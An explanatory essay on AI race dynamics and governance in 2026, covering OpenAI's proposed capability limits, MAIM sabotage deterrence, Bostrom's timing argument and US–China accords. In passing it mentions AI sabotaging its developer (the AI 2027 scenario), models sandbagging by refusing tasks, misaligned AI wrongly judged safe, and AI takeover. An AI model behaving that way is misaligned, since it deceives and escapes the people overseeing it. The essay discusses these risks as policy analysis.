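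The pauses were also short. If AI capabilities double every three and a half months, as METR's time horizons suggested at the start of the year, a rival that kept working would gain about 7 per cent on a company that stopped completely for 11 days, and about 31 per cent on one that stopped for six weeks. Neither company stopped completely, so they probably lost less ground than this. The pauses show that companies can restrain themselves for a few weeks, especially after an embarrassing failure, but they are little evidence that a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

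OpenAI largely agrees. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued for common rules partly because OpenAI's September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked other developers to promise the same (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They would raise the limits as safety methods improved, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban.

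Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, starting with the ability to monitor its AI reliably. OpenAI would set the limits partly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

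When capability is measured by perplexity, a developer can't easily make a model seem less capable by having it refuse tasks. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which is a large omission. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, and until somebody does, each company can still gain by crossing a limit first.

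### Deter

States might not need a treaty if each could sabotage the others' AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If a country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack. Expecting this, no country would make the attempt. In the payoff table, sabotage would reduce the lone racer's payoff from 80 to something much lower.

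Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing incentives states already have and aren't calling for attacks, just as people who analysed nuclear deterrence weren't calling for nuclear war. They contrast MAIM with calls for one country to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, and with the idea of using advanced AI to melt everyone else's AI chips. They think MAIM could discourage dangerous projects without escalation if states maintain it carefully.

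MAIM is modelled on the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", in which each side threatens to punish a nuclear attack with the missiles that survive it. But a superintelligence might be able to disarm its owner's enemies, so they would have to act before it was finished, and they could do that only if they knew how close it was.

A state can detect a missile launch from space, but a breakthrough in training may cause no visible change at a data centre. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would usually have less information.

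Suppose that 5 per cent of large AI projects are about to give their owners a decisive advantage, and that spies raise the alarm about roughly 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless projects, and the victims might retaliate. But if the state waited for certainty, it might act too late, especially if AI capabilities were doubling every month.

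One reply is that states could tie the threat of sabotage to something easier to see than progress, such as a very large project's refusal to be inspected. This would give the project's owner a reason to let inspectors in. It is a much better version of MAIM, but it needs the same verification methods as a treaty and works best against projects that need huge data centres. No threat of sabotage would help against a misaligned AI that its makers wrongly believed to be safe, unless their rivals understood it better than they did.

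### Lead

Some people think that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so the safest outcome is for a careful developer or country to build it first. That developer or country could then use its lead to test the AI properly, and the rest of the world would avoid living under a dictator's superintelligence. In a passage that Willison quotes, Amodei warns that authoritarian states might overtake the United States and build stronger AI than American companies have.

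The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The United States limits the chips China can buy, and the most advanced one available under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. That November, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent computing power.

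A lead protects people only if it is long enough and the leader is willing to use it for safety work. Suppose that six months of extra testing would halve the risk from a new system. A company nine months ahead could do the testing and still finish first, but a company two months ahead could not. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead when it finds signs of sabotage by its AI, and its committee votes to carry on. A leader may also lose customers with each safety test, or be tempted by sole control of a superintelligence, which again raises the danger of a coup.

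Every competitor can also believe that it is the careful one. If A races because it distrusts B, B has more reason to race, and both end up in the bottom-right cell of the table, with a 40 per cent risk. Xi has his own objection to an American lead. He said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

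Those who want America to lead can reply that limiting China's access to chips widens the lead without requiring anyone's trust. If China falls two years behind, American companies can slow down without losing. This may be how Amodei can favour both a slower pace and an American lead. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing one another, so the American government would have to make them use the lead to work on safety.

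### What a delay would cost

Bostrom gave a different reason to hurry in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom wrote that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). He meant that people already die of ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Many people would accept such an operation, though most would refuse to play Russian roulette.

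Bostrom considers what would be best for people who are alive today. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed them was below 97 per cent. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same figure. He did not mean that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable, and his later models allow for the possibility that the thousandth extra year may be worth less to someone than the tenth. Accepting a high risk is still often the better choice in those models.

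Waiting can be better than launching at once if safety is improving. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today and everyone who lived to see a safe superintelligence would benefit equally. On those assumptions, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to below about 19.4 per cent, and a ten-year delay if it lowered it to below about 13.7 per cent. A delay that produced no safety research would let more people die without lowering the risk.

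Bostrom often favours moving quickly until AI is very capable and then pausing briefly before using it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn more from studying a nearly finished superintelligence than from guessing about it years earlier. But the end of a race may be the hardest time to stop, because a developer that pauses could lose everything to a rival that doesn't. The plan therefore needs either an agreement among rivals to pause or a leader far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken.

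The calculation also leaves out future generations. If their lives count as much as ours, even a small cut in the risk of extinction could be worth decades of delay. Bostrom acknowledges this in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he had planned to analyse timing from this impersonal point of view too, but set it aside because the paper was already long. He doesn't claim to have found the best date all things considered.

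People alive today might reject the surgery as well. Some care more about their children's survival than about living for centuries, and nobody can opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. The mathematician Olle Häggström groups Bostrom with Amodei as someone who argues for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper does show that an indefinite ban has a downside that its supporters ought to weigh. It helps much less in deciding whether to wait five years, because that depends on how quickly the risk would fall, which nobody knows.

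### What governments had done by December 2026

The American government's main step was a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. A few days later, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

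According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed with officials on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January deadline. The auditors could become useful if they are free to publish what they find. But the accord does not stop a company from building a superintelligence, and a company can leave without penalty. Trump's administration has also ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models.

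The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

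After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

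The military agreement is worth having, since an AI that needs a person's approval to start a war has one more obstacle to taking over. It doesn't limit how capable that AI may become, though. The warning channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if states may resort to sabotage. But it relies on each country to report its own incidents, so it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. Neither country could safely hold back without a way to detect such runs.
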